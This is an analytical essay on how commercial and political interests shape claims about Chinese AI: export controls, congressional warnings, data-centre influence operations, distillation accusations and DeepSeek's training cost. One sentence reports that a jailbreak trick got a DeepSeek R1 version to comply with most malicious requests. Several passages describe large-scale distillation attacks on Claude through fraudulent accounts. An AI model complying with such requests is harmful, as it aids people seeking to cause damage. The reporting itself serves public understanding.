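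The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, and better at hiding from patients and doctors who had received which treatment. The bias may instead come from choices that checks on these methods miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or leaving bad results unpublished. As with think tanks, part of the difference may also come from selection rather than bias, because companies have reason to run expensive trials on the drugs that seem most likely to work.

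The 1.27 figure can't be applied directly to think tanks. A drug trial tests a narrow question, usually with a main measure set in advance, and counts what happens to patients. A report on China's intentions may do none of these things, which gives a biased author more freedom, so funding could have a larger effect. The effect could also be smaller, because a drug company usually has far more at stake in one trial than a donor has in one report.

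Tests of AI models are a closer parallel. Z.ai's own coding tests made GLM-5.2 look closer to the best American models than CAISI's broader tests did. Z.ai could choose its tests, much as a drug company can choose which rival treatment to compare its drug with, so it didn't have to falsify anything to get that result.

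## Why do warnings about China do well in Congress?

Warnings about China do well in Congress because both parties can use them and members who give false ones rarely face consequences. In 2026, an advocacy group claimed in a report, on weak evidence, that China was behind Americans' opposition to data centres. Within 23 days, a senator had repeated the claim in a request for a federal investigation.

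### What a false alarm costs

Legislators may lose an election for ignoring a threat that turns out to be real, but they usually lose little by warning of one that never appears, because voters have lost interest by the time anyone can tell. Kennedy, for example, had already won the presidency when satellite photographs disproved the missile gap. Many warnings about China also come with no date by which they could be proved wrong.

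Suppose a legislator honestly thinks a threat has probability p of being real. Missing a real threat would cost her M in political terms, and a false alarm would cost her F. Warning is then the safer choice if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If missing a real threat would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, an analyst should warn whenever the probability that the threat is real is above 10%. Honest warnings given right at that threshold would be wrong nine times out of ten.

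Caution of this kind can be sensible for a country too, just as people insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen. But a false alarm can waste billions of dollars or lose exporters a market, and the legislator who raised it bears almost none of that loss. As an illustration, if the two mistakes were equally harmful to the country, it would want to act only when p was above 50%, while she would sound the alarm once p reached 10%. Legislators also seldom attach a probability to a warning, so voters can't tell whether they think the threat is 10% or 90% likely.

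### Does the China label help a bill?

House votes suggest that measures aimed at China have unusually bipartisan support. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create its select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In March 2024 it voted 352 to 65 for a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and a version of that bill became law.

Warnings about China persuade Congress less when they are used to support a policy that is mainly about something else. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws said that America would lose the race with China without it, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Members who were happy to vote against a Chinese company would not override their own states to compete with China.

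A good way to test how much citing China helps a bill would be to compare bills with similar contents and sponsors, some justified by China and some not, and see which got further. A handful of votes is too little evidence. A count of bills that mention China wouldn't settle the question either, because most bills of any kind die, and members introduce many of them mainly to show where they stand. Sponsors may also mention China most often in bills that already have support.

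The China argument lets members break with their own side. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres in March 2026, two Democrats attacked it on national security grounds. Mark Warner called the bill "idiocy" that would give China the edge, and John Fetterman called it "China First".

### How hearings select evidence

Committee leaders decide who testifies, and the majority party usually chooses most of the witnesses. This selection can make a hearing misleading even if no witness says anything false.

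House rules give the public some information about witnesses' interests. A witness from outside government must submit a CV and disclose any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government payments related to the subject of the hearing. The disclosure covers the previous 36 months and includes money that went to an organisation the witness represents. These witnesses must also say whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

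House disclosure rules for witnesses were written mainly to cover government money, so they leave out most of the interests that matter in the debate about Chinese AI. A think-tank scholar does not have to name the American companies that fund the think tank, and an investor does not have to list shares in a company where he holds no position. The Senate has no equivalent rule that applies to all its committees.

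The Senate's first hearings on governing AI show who gets invited to testify. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. She sorted the 21 witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages of one to six lines from 15 hours of testimony into themes.

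Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts industry's share at ten of sixteen, although she lists 21 witnesses. Her own table gives a range of answers:

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| People she lists only as current industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also academics and researchers she lists as having industry ties | 11 | 52% |
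| Also people who had left the industry | 13 | 62% |

The last group includes William Saunders, who appeared at the final hearing as a former OpenAI insider, so it would be odd to count him as a voice for the companies. Industry was the largest single group, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong.

She found three themes that industry witnesses raised and senators repeated. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits, and the second was that nobody can stop it. She calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects faked media, warned the senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. William Dally of Nvidia wanted them to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China insists that AI reinforce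 the Communist Party's values.

Coons was right about that, since China's rules do require it, but Leach's method isn't designed to check which statements are true. She also chose the passages by herself, gives examples without counting how often each theme came up, and looked specifically for ideas the industry had shaped. Her study is stronger evidence that the China argument came up in these hearings than that it dominated them.

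She observes that senators often repeated a witness's claim without its qualifications, a pattern that applies well beyond these hearings. For example, Sam Altman told them that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

### The select committee

The House Select Committee on the CCP may have an incentive to exaggerate Chinese strength, because a committee set up to watch a rival has more to do if the rival is dangerous. It does promote alarm in some ways. Its April 2025 report on DeepSeek, for example, called the company's chatbot the party's "latest tool for spying, stealing, and subverting" American export controls.

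But the committee has also argued that Chinese technology is weak. When it opposed Nvidia's H20 sales, it relied on the official estimate of Huawei's output, which was far below Nvidia's and suited its case for tighter controls. The committee holds that Chinese AI is dangerous and that it depends on American technology, and both claims support restricting sales.

The committee's witnesses can make the same case with accurate figures. Mahmood (2026) testified to the committee that April, in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. He directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He began with Epoch's estimate that China was about seven months behind and said that its "ambitions outstrip its abilities". He argued that China is dangerous because it makes up for its weakness by stealing.

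Some of his evidence is strong. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing more than two thousand pages of trade secrets. Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but its figures are specific and its own records could confirm them.

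His other inferences go further than the evidence. He argues that Chinese models stay a few months behind so consistently that copying is the natural explanation. But the lag has ranged from four to 14 months, and a chip shortage or the spread of published research could also keep China behind by a similar amount. He also says Chinese law leaves Chinese researchers in American laboratories "little choice but to comply" with Beijing's spies. The law creates a real risk, but he treats the worst case as typical.

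Defining the threat as theft also makes it consistent with almost any measurement of China's lag. The committee can take a shrinking lag as evidence that China is stealing successfully, and a steady or growing one as evidence that it still needs to steal. Mahmood may still be right about the thefts, but better data on the lag are unlikely to change the committee's message.

### The claim about data centres

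In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre near them, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans (described in Roth, 2026, *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*). Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant nearby.

On 29 April Sanders held his panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Both have government ties, and Xue formally advises China's cabinet. Those ties are a reason for caution about what they said, but they also mean the two scholars know more than most American witnesses about what Beijing is planning. The criticism that followed shows why Congress seldom hears from such people. Days later, Capelouto (2026) wrote in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that China was becoming an "all-purpose bogeyman" in arguments about slowing down AI.

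The main source for the larger claim is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published on 18 May. It describes three streams of foreign influence:

- Chinese and Russian state media, which ran stories about data centres and rising electricity bills;
- American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and has close ties to Chinese state media;
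- foundations set up by the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British billionaire Alan Parker.

The largest number in the report comes from the third stream, which isn't Chinese. The institute says that foreign-tied charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups, but these groups work on all sorts of causes. It also cites a narrower count, in which 12 groups opposing data centres received $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish. That is about 2% of the larger figure, and it includes money for the groups' other work. The "cleanest single chain" the institute could find is a $1.3 million grant from Wyss's foundation to the charitable arm of a financial reform group, which was one of more than 230 organisations to sign a letter calling for a moratorium.

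The institute also finds it suspicious that Sanders introduced his bill only 107 days after that letter. Organised lobbying is a good explanation for the speed, but a public letter signed by 230 organisations is obviously organised lobbying, and the timing doesn't show who paid for it.

The evidence about Singham is stronger. A New York Times investigation in 2023 found that his groups worked together, often followed Beijing's line, and had supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war group his wife co-founded. CodePink now campaigns against data centres. It is unclear whether the Chinese government pays for or directs any of this. The institute leaves it to investigators to establish whether the three streams coordinate.

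### How the claim grew

Tom Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department on 10 June to investigate. His letter cites two sources, the institute's report and the Times article, which predates the dispute about data centres. He accepted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs but described a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party", although the institute had not shown that anyone led it.

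Cotton also wrote in his letter that "various investigations have found" that the Chinese government is the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. In the institute's report, "ultimate paymaster" comes from a Delhi Police charge sheet, a formal accusation against an Indian news site that Singham had funded. The report's conclusion nevertheless describes the payments as "judicially identified" as Chinese. The Washington Times (2026) then reported that Cotton had "disclosed the Chinese effort".

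Others in Congress were more careful. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on whether they saw evidence of Chinese influence. This was sensible because the agencies may have records the public doesn't. In July, a House letter to the Justice Department (Gooden, 2026) cited a second report by the institute and a Fox News story that a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding of left-wing groups. When Cotton wrote, prosecutors had charged none of the groups with failing to register as foreign agents.

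### What investigators found

The best-documented case of Chinese activity is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on the day of Cotton's letter. It describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned and named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for English comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted these on X from accounts that posed as Americans, often with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

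OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, because it stayed on one platform and most of the posts got little or no response. Ben Nimmo, who leads these investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no signs the operators had succeeded. OpenAI needs enormous data centres, so it would gain if the public saw opposition to them as Chinese. Its statement that the campaign failed deserves extra weight because it goes against that interest.

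That finding was easily overlooked. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, retold OpenAI's report without mentioning the lack of engagement and called for sanctions. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that X had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy policy.

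The strongest evidence of wider activity comes from Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), which identified coordinated campaigns by China and Russia between January and June. Alethea sells protection against online threats, so it has some interest in finding them, but it describes the foreign activity as "layering atop genuine local opposition". Graphika, which also analyses social media, was more sceptical in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. It had seen no large foreign campaign, only a network of accounts that occasionally mentioned American technology companies and some Facebook pages, many with administrators in Bangladesh, that may exist just to make money.

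Two other sceptics would have reason to blame China for opposition to data centres. DiResta, who studies influence operations for a living, concludes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that China "didn't manufacture that opposition" but is exploiting it. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, thinks much of the opposition is misguided, so a Chinese plot would suit his argument. He still finds the evidence weak and says he can always trace the panic to American sources, though he grants that China has an interest in slowing construction.

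The size of the change in opinion also counts against the larger claim. According to Axios, University of Pennsylvania surveys found that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points between early spring and August, to 61%. The increase represents roughly 30 million adults. A few hundred accounts that hardly anyone reads can't explain a shift of that size. Higher electricity bills and nearby construction are plausible causes.

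None of this rules out secret payments. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR he couldn't exclude them but said "we haven't found much".

### Who gains

Several people who promote the claim have money in AI. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes the investor Kevin O'Leary, who wanted to build a data centre in Utah about twice the size of Manhattan. After local people objected, he said his team had found "two cells" in the state working for China, and that millions of dollars from the Communist Party were involved. One of the two organisations he accused, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with its previous decade. Both organisations deny the accusation, and O'Leary didn't answer NPR's questions. He later agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its planned size.

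NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, has also warned of foreign disinformation about data centres, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). The Bitcoin Policy Institute campaigns for American computing infrastructure, and its report was written by a former employee of Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency company that also builds infrastructure for AI. Opponents of data centres benefit from the opposite claim, that foreign influence is imaginary, but OpenAI and Alethea have shown that claim to be wrong.

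Blaming China lets a legislator support data centres without telling voters that their worries are foolish. This approach has limits, because so many of those voters oppose the centres. When asked about Cotton's letter, Sanders said that Cotton should talk to people in small Republican towns (Broadband Breakfast, *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash*, 2026).

People were still making the claim in November. Catenacci (2026) reported in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center* that a chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party with links to Singham's network, had helped residents stop a project near Atlanta. The chapter may well have helped, but seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre near their home, so a socialist group that joins such a campaign will often be on the winning side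 whether or not it made any difference.

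## Who gains from saying that China is far behind?

Others besides the House select committee describe Chinese AI as both dangerous and dependent on American technology. Supporters of export controls, American AI developers, advocates of slower AI development and governments can all gain from saying that China is behind, but most also need it to look strong in some way. Many say that Chinese chips are weak but Chinese models are close to American ones because Chinese developers copy them. These claims could all be true, but outsiders can hardly check how much the copying helps, and much of the policy depends on that.

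### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Supporters of export controls have to show that the controls work, or Washington might drop them. They also have to show that China is still a threat, or Washington would have no reason to tighten the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, calls the controls "incredibly successful" but also says that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence.

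The two statements are consistent, because the controls restrict chips and a country can be further behind in chips than in models. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It says Chinese models have stayed close because of talented researchers, smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and distillation of American models. It also says a weaker model can be a concern, because a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

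Anthropic then describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened the controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, roughly where they are now. The outcome Anthropic warns about is therefore largely a continuation of the present. Anthropic would reply that a few months will matter more when AI is much more powerful.

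Anthropic wants more money for enforcing export controls, tighter rules on chipmaking tools and foreign data centres, a law that makes distillation attacks clearly illegal, and government support for exports of American AI. All of these would help its business. The controls lose it little revenue, because it sells neither chips nor access to Claude in China, and they leave its Chinese competitors with less computing power. Its refusal to sell Claude in China is some evidence that it believes its own warning, though Beijing might not have approved Claude anyway.

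As with the select committee's claims about theft, almost any measured lag could seem to support the controls, but Anthropic has at least given a number and a date. Washington has since restricted remote access to chips, so if Anthropic is right, the lag should start to grow well before 2028.

### Rivals who look like copycats

An American developer gains if customers think its cheaper Chinese rivals sell unreliable copies. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign developers who rely on distillation build on "fragile foundations" and should have little confidence in their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts* reports that the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreigners about the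 risks of using such models. American and Chinese companies compete for many of the same foreign customers.

The claims that Chinese models are copies and that they are dangerous are in tension, but both could be true, because a copy can be as good as the original. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September of wide-scale distillation, and that Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. If both companies are right, calling a model "derivative" describes who did the original work, not how well the model performs. Anthropic's warning also goes partly against its commercial interest, because customers learn from it that a Chinese model matches one of Anthropic's best at hacking.

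In *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joe Grogan, a former adviser to President Trump, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of treating their business worries as a national emergency. He identifies a real motive but doesn't examine whether Chinese companies copied anything.

Other American companies have the opposite interest. On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection. Meta released an open-weight model in August and said it had used distillation throughout training, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Broad limits on distillation could hurt both Meta's models and Nvidia's chip sales to developers of open models.

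### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the 16 million suspicious exchanges the company found to MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, comes first in the announcement but made less than 1% of the exchanges.

Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, shared payment methods and technical data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That is hard to explain as ordinary use, but Anthropic published only descriptions and totals, without the logs others would need to confirm them. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published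 *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

OpenAI made similar accusations. In February it told the House select committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security. In September it said it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The agencies may have their own evidence. But in June the White House had ordered agencies to work with AI companies against distillation, so the advisory may rest partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic and isn't clearly an independent confirmation.

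Moonshot has denied that it develops its models through distillation. When Kratsios accused it in July of stealing from Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. He joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

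Xian's reply is persuasive against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, but less so against the agencies' later allegation that Moonshot used Fable's outputs for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers do that work after the long first stage of training, so some of it could fit into two weeks. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, but also said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The second point is at least partly right, since Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In July the ministry claimed that "many"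 American companies had distilled Chinese models, but the statement quoted in The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* names none.

Outsiders have some evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes Chinese research that openly imitates how Western models reason, though this doesn't show what Moonshot or DeepSeek did. Mahmood points out that DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, because the model could have picked up the name from the many ChatGPT outputs on the web.

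Comparing outputs will probably become less useful. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that developers can now use strong open-weight models as teachers, so a Chinese model that resembles Claude may have been trained on the outputs of another Chinese model.

A lawsuit could force both sides to produce records. But a Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Several Chinese developers probably did train on the outputs of American models, since the practice is common and OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other, describe similar methods. Claims about how much they took still rest largely on what the accusers have said.

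### How much copying helps

Even a proven distillation campaign might have done little to improve a model. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. He thinks this data could improve the later stages of training but doesn't consider it "a crucial factor". Developers also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and they can't copy those attempts from another model. Lambert helps build open models that use distilled data, so he would lose from a crackdown on distillation.

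He calls DeepSeek's share negligible, which may be too strong. His assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange puts DeepSeek's share at 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. Improving a leading model is much harder, but DeepSeek's share isn't trivial.

Epoch estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by "several times" but doesn't close it. Distillation also helps with some skills more than others. A small model distilled from R1 scored 93% on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97%, but only 49% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 72%.

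The same logarithmic rule as for compliance costs gives a rough estimate of the effect on the American lead. Suppose again that America's tenfold advantage in computing power explains the whole seven months, and that distillation makes Chinese computing power go d times as far. America's effective advantage is then only 10/d. Without distillation it would be the full 10, and the lead would be

7 / (1 − log₁₀ d) months.

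| Distillation makes Chinese computing power go | American lead without distillation |
|---|---|
| No further (d = 1) | 7 months |
| Twice as far | 10 months |
| Three times as far | 13 months |
| Five times as far | 23 months |

Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would therefore be realistic if distillation were worth a factor of about three to five, which fits Epoch's guess. If Lambert is right, stopping distillation would add much less. These figures probably overstate the policy's effect, because the rule leaves out talent and published research, and nobody can stop distillation completely.

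Even Mahmood, who wants action against distillation, told the select committee that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. MiniMax made nearly four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in February, yet Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek built the Chinese models that did best in the 2026 measurements. This suggests that more copying doesn't guarantee a better model, though Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected.

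A better test of China's reliance on distillation has begun. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anonymous sources say that Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, but nobody has published technical evidence of this. If distillation is the core of China's strategy and all the American developers block it, the next Chinese models should fall further behind. But the new limits on rented chips arrived at almost the same time, so a longer lag could have either cause.

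Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a developer needs advanced chips to do it on a large scale. Lambert argues that chip controls encourage distillation, because a developer short of chips can pay an American company to generate training data, which is easier than smuggling thousands of chips. Both can be right, in which case tighter controls would make distillation harder but also more tempting.

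### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost was for V3, the model R1 was built on. According to PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026), DeepSeek reported that V3 needed 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. That comes to almost exactly $2 an hour, so the figure is the price of renting chips for the final training of one model. It doesn't include salaries, failed experiments or buying the chips.

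DeepSeek's training cost figure doesn't show how many chips the company owned, so a hidden stockpile would not contradict it. Training would take 58 days with 2,000 chips. With 50,000 that all worked equally well, it would take a little over two days and cost the same, at $2 per chip per hour.

The hours themselves look plausible. Epoch estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Dividing this by the reported hours gives about 400 trillion calculations per second per chip, less than half of what an H800 can do in theory. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch's estimate presumably uses some of DeepSeek's own figures.

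Epoch also guesses that OpenAI's o1 took about ten times as much computing power to train as R1. At the same price and efficiency, o1's training would have cost around $56 million. Comparing the two training runs is fairer than comparing one Chinese run with an American company's whole budget. DeepSeek was efficient, but Epoch says many claims that R1 was extremely cheap are overstated.

The claims about banned chips mostly concern later models. Anthropic cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that American companies are not allowed to sell to China. If so, DeepSeek broke or evaded the controls, but that is weak evidence about what V3 cost in 2024.

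The American agencies object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure omits the true cost of distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). DeepSeek probably paid little for such data. Even 4 billion tokens at an assumed $60 per million would have cost $240,000, or about 4% of the stated figure. The omission matters much more for estimating the cost of building such a model without copying another, because that includes the cost of the American models.

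A low estimate of DeepSeek's spending makes the company look good and helps opponents of export controls argue that chips matter less than the US government thinks. Investors in American AI companies, which spend far more, find a high estimate reassuring. Supporters of the controls can cite hidden chips or distillation to explain why DeepSeek did so well despite them.

### A lead large enough to spend

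Advocates of a pause gain from a long American lead, because a country that pauses for six months stays ahead only if its lead is longer than that or its rival pauses too. Anthropic similarly argues that a large lead makes it easier to talk to China about safety, and that close competition pushes companies to release models without enough testing.

Some people who want AI development to slow down still describe China as close behind America. On a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin dismissed the idea that China would win if America slowed down. Graylin, a technology scholar who favours regulation, also said that Chinese models were within 2% or 3% of American ones on benchmarks, and that a Chinese food-delivery company had trained a very large model on 50,000 Huawei chips.

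Graylin's claim that America's lead is tiny goes partly against his own interest, because a tiny lead leaves little time for a pause. But it supports his other arguments, that America spends too much on racing and that denying China chips doesn't work. He also argues that China already regulates AI more strictly than America does, so his case doesn't depend on an American lead. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue against a race based more on China's intentions than on its weakness.

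The two arguments for slowing down rest on opposite assumptions about the lead over China. One is that a long lead makes a pause safe, and the other is that a short lead suggests racing gains little. A seven-month lead is too short for a long pause but too long to dismiss.

### Governments that are winning

Governments like to report success. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying in September 2026 that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". The measurements support his claim that the US is ahead, at least for the best models, but whether it will stay ahead is a forecast.

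The same administration also needs the lead to look fragile when it asks for action. That month the acting head of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, warned that distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap". There is a similar tension in Kratsios's statements. In April he cast doubt on the reliability of distilled models, but in July he accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis then ranked third in the world.

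Jacob Helberg, by then an under secretary of state, repeated the accusation and called the alleged conduct "a heist". He had planned to keep a stake in OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, and that is a reason to ask for the evidence.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to report success. It wants Chinese models to look original, and its claim that Americans copy them makes China look like a leader. Admitting that Chinese companies depend on American models or chips would undermine its campaign for self-sufficiency.

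### What Chinese developers say about themselves

Some of China's best-known developers have contradicted that message. In January 2026, senior figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team was one of them. Tang Jie of Z.ai said that "the truth may be" that the gap was widening. The speakers blamed a lack of resources and American chip controls.

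These statements deserve some weight because they could hurt the speakers' companies. Z.ai and MiniMax had just listed their shares in Hong Kong, and a newly listed company normally wants investors to hear good news. On the other hand, the companies had already sold the shares, and low expectations are easier to beat.

One analyst suggested that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. This is plausible, since Trump had agreed to the sales in December and the remaining obstacle was the Chinese government. But developers who really were short of chips would have said the same thing, so the timing doesn't show that they exaggerated. Any lobbying had little success, because Beijing later blocked most of the imports.

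In Washington, the same complaint suggests that the controls work. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed fears that imports would slow China's self-sufficiency. Someone trying to persuade Beijing to allow imports would say the same. Anthropic takes such remarks as confirmation, but it says Chinese officials who call the controls futile are "likely angling to influence US policymakers". Both groups have a motive, so Anthropic is applying an uneven standard of proof.

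By June, Tang sounded more confident and told Musk that China would match Anthropic's Fable before early 2027. He could have believed both statements, because new models had come out in between. But the measured lag had changed much less than his tone, and he had gone from explaining a chip shortage in January to answering a rival in June.

### What each group tends to say

The table shows each group's usual position, from which individual members often depart.

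| Group | On Chinese models | On Chinese chips | Policy it serves | Where its interests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nearly level | Strong and growing fast | Fewer limits on chip sales | Controls on chipmaking tools hold back Huawei |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Close, but partly copied | Weak (Anthropic) | Action on distillation, chip controls; fewer state laws (OpenAI) | Warnings tell customers that cheaper rivals are good |
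| Meta | Strong competitors | Seldom discussed | Freedom to distil and to release open models; fewer state laws | Chinese rivals can use its open models too |
| Supporters of export controls | Close, but dependent on America | Far behind | Tighter controls | The controls must look effective but inadequate |
| Defence contractors and advisers | Catching up or racing to AGI | Seldom discussed | More spending on military AI and research | Some invest in companies that the resulting policies could hurt |
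| China hawks in Congress | Dangerous and stolen | Too weak to replace Nvidia's | Restrictions on Chinese companies | Voters oppose the data centres that a race requires |
| US administration | Behind, but closing the gap by theft | Limited | Credit for its policies; sanctions | It allows some chip sales to the rival it warns about |
| Advocates of a slower pace | Months behind, or not racing | No common view | Regulation, a pause or a treaty | A long lead makes a pause safe, but a short one makes racing look futile |
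| Chinese developers | Strong to customers, behind when asking for chips | Scarce | Investment and access to Nvidia's chips | Admitting weakness may worry investors |
| Chinese government | Original and competitive | Increasingly self-sufficient | Domestic chips; no US sanctions | Its developers still want American chips |

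## How much should a reader discount an interested source?

The right discount depends on how likely the source was to make the claim if the claim were false. If a company would call China a close rival whatever the evidence showed, a reader learns almost nothing when it does. The claim may still be true, so the reader should judge it on the other evidence. Rejecting every interested source would leave very little to read, because nearly everyone who writes about Chinese AI has something to gain.

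Sometimes a motive has no visible effect. DellaVigna and Hermle (2014), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, studied film reviews in newspapers and magazines whose owners also owned film studios. Reviewers at The Wall Street Journal had a reason to favor films from 20th Century Fox, as did reviewers at Time with films from Warner Bros. After allowing for differences in taste, the study found no sign that reviewers favored films from their owners' studios.

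In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) found only two studies that measured how conflicts of interest affect published economics. Both found that results leaned towards the interested party. In one, central bank economists reported larger benefits from quantitative easing, the banks' own policy of buying bonds to support the economy, than other economists did. Knowing that a source has a motive therefore isn't enough to tell how biased its claims are, or whether they are biased at all.

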